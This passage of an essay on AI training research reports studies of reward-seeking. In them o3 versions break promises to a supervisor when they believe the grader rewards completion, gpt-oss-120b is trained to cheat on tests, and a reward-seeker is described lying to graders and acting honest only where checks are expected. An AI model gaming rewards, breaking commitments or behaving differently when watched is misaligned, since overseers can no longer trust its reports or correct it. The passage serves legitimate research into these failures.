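The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Most of the tests used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

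In one test, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
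| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version often stated the conflict in its written reasoning and then did what it believed the grader rewarded.

These figures don't show that training made o3 more likely to break promises in general. Before reading any of the documents, the early version broke its promise well over 40 percent of the time, and the late version about 87 percent. The researchers suspect that reading about honesty made both versions more honest, whatever preferences the documents described. The comparison between the two stories is more informative because both include the same subjects. It shows that late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

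The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce the effect, or something particular to o3's training may have caused it. Højmark and colleagues report related results for a second model, gpt-oss-120b. After it was trained to cheat on programming tests, it followed the grader far more, and the average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits Dalrymple's suspicion about code quite well, although the model was taught to cheat deliberately.

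### Why reward-seeking might spread

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase because it works in many tasks. A model that learns to work out what the grader checks can use that skill on any graded task, whereas learning to write good tests only helps it write tests.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

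A simplified calculation shows why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either by a habit suited to that kind of task or by reasoning about the grader, and it starts out a thousand times more likely to use the habit. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of both approaches, because both would have earned the reward. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still a thousand times more likely. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 kinds of task, each habit's weight has doubled only once. Reasoning about the grader works on all of them, so its weight has doubled 20 times, or grown about a millionfold, and it is now about 500 times more likely than any one habit.

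An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between reward-seeking becoming dominant and not is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety in training are both on logarithmic scales.

Honesty is also a general strategy, and the same calculation would favour it if honest work earned the reward in every kind of task. But some tasks reward dishonesty, for example when a grader accepts a false report that the work is finished. A reward-seeker can lie in those tasks and be honest in the rest, so it scores higher overall than a model that is always honest. Developers could reduce this advantage by making graders harder to fool, and a few bad graders might matter less if the model was already honest most of the time.

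The starting point matters because training can reward only what a model actually does. In a standard simple model of learning with two strategies, the share p that uses the better one grows in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (difference in reward)

With the same difference in reward, a strategy that the model uses in 30 percent of its attempts grows about 21 times as fast as one it uses in 1 percent. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects the result, describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Text training helps determine which behaviours are common when reinforcement learning begins, so it could give honesty a head start, but also cheating, since human text contains plenty of that too.

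### Whether the concept disappears or stops mattering

The o3 results suggest that later training left the model's moral concepts in place but weakened their influence on what it did. When the late version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9 percent of the time, less often than the early version did in either condition. It could hardly have done this without being able to tell which action kept the promise. Training hadn't destroyed that ability, and the model used it to do what it believed the grader rewarded.

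This evidence covers one kind of promise in one programming environment. The model may have kept a rough idea of honesty but lost finer distinctions, such as whether the supervisor would have released it from the promise. When a neural network learns a new task, it can also lose abilities it is no longer trained on. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton thinks it is completely curable. Long enough reinforcement learning on code, with no human text mixed in, might weaken concepts that the coding tasks never require.

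The Diplomacy programs show how hard it is to distinguish these possibilities from outside. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested DNVI, which first learned to imitate people and then trained by self-play with no penalty for straying from human play. Its moves became less and less like people's. Against a mixed group of programs it averaged 15 percent, only slightly better than the 13 percent for DORA, which had never learned from people, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent. Starting with human data helped little in the long run without something to preserve what the program had learned from it. But DNVI's network might still have contained information about how people play that no longer affected its choices, and no one can tell from its moves alone whether it did.

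Researchers can look inside a model for a better answer. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which used probes to show that the model represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from others. This distinction grew during training. When the researchers altered the model's activations to weaken its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. So reinforcement learning had strengthened a concept of the grader that influenced the model's actions. McGrath and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for AlphaZero's chess concepts.

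The same method could test a moral concept. Researchers could train a probe to detect the concept of betrayal in a model that has learned only from text, then follow the model through reinforcement learning. At each stage, they would measure how well a probe could detect betrayal in stories the model had never seen, and how much strengthening or weakening the model's representation of betrayal changed its actions. If detection got worse, training would be removing the concept. If detection stayed the same but the effect on actions shrank, the model would be becoming something like the amoralist, who knows what betrayal is but is no longer moved by it.

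To repair the model, its developers would have to teach it the concept again if it had lost the concept entirely, or reconnect the concept to its choices if only the influence had gone. In the second case, rewarding honest behaviour might not be enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may respond to such training by updating its beliefs about what graders reward in those situations. It would then be honest wherever it expected a grader to check, for the same reason it had cheated before, which was to get reward.
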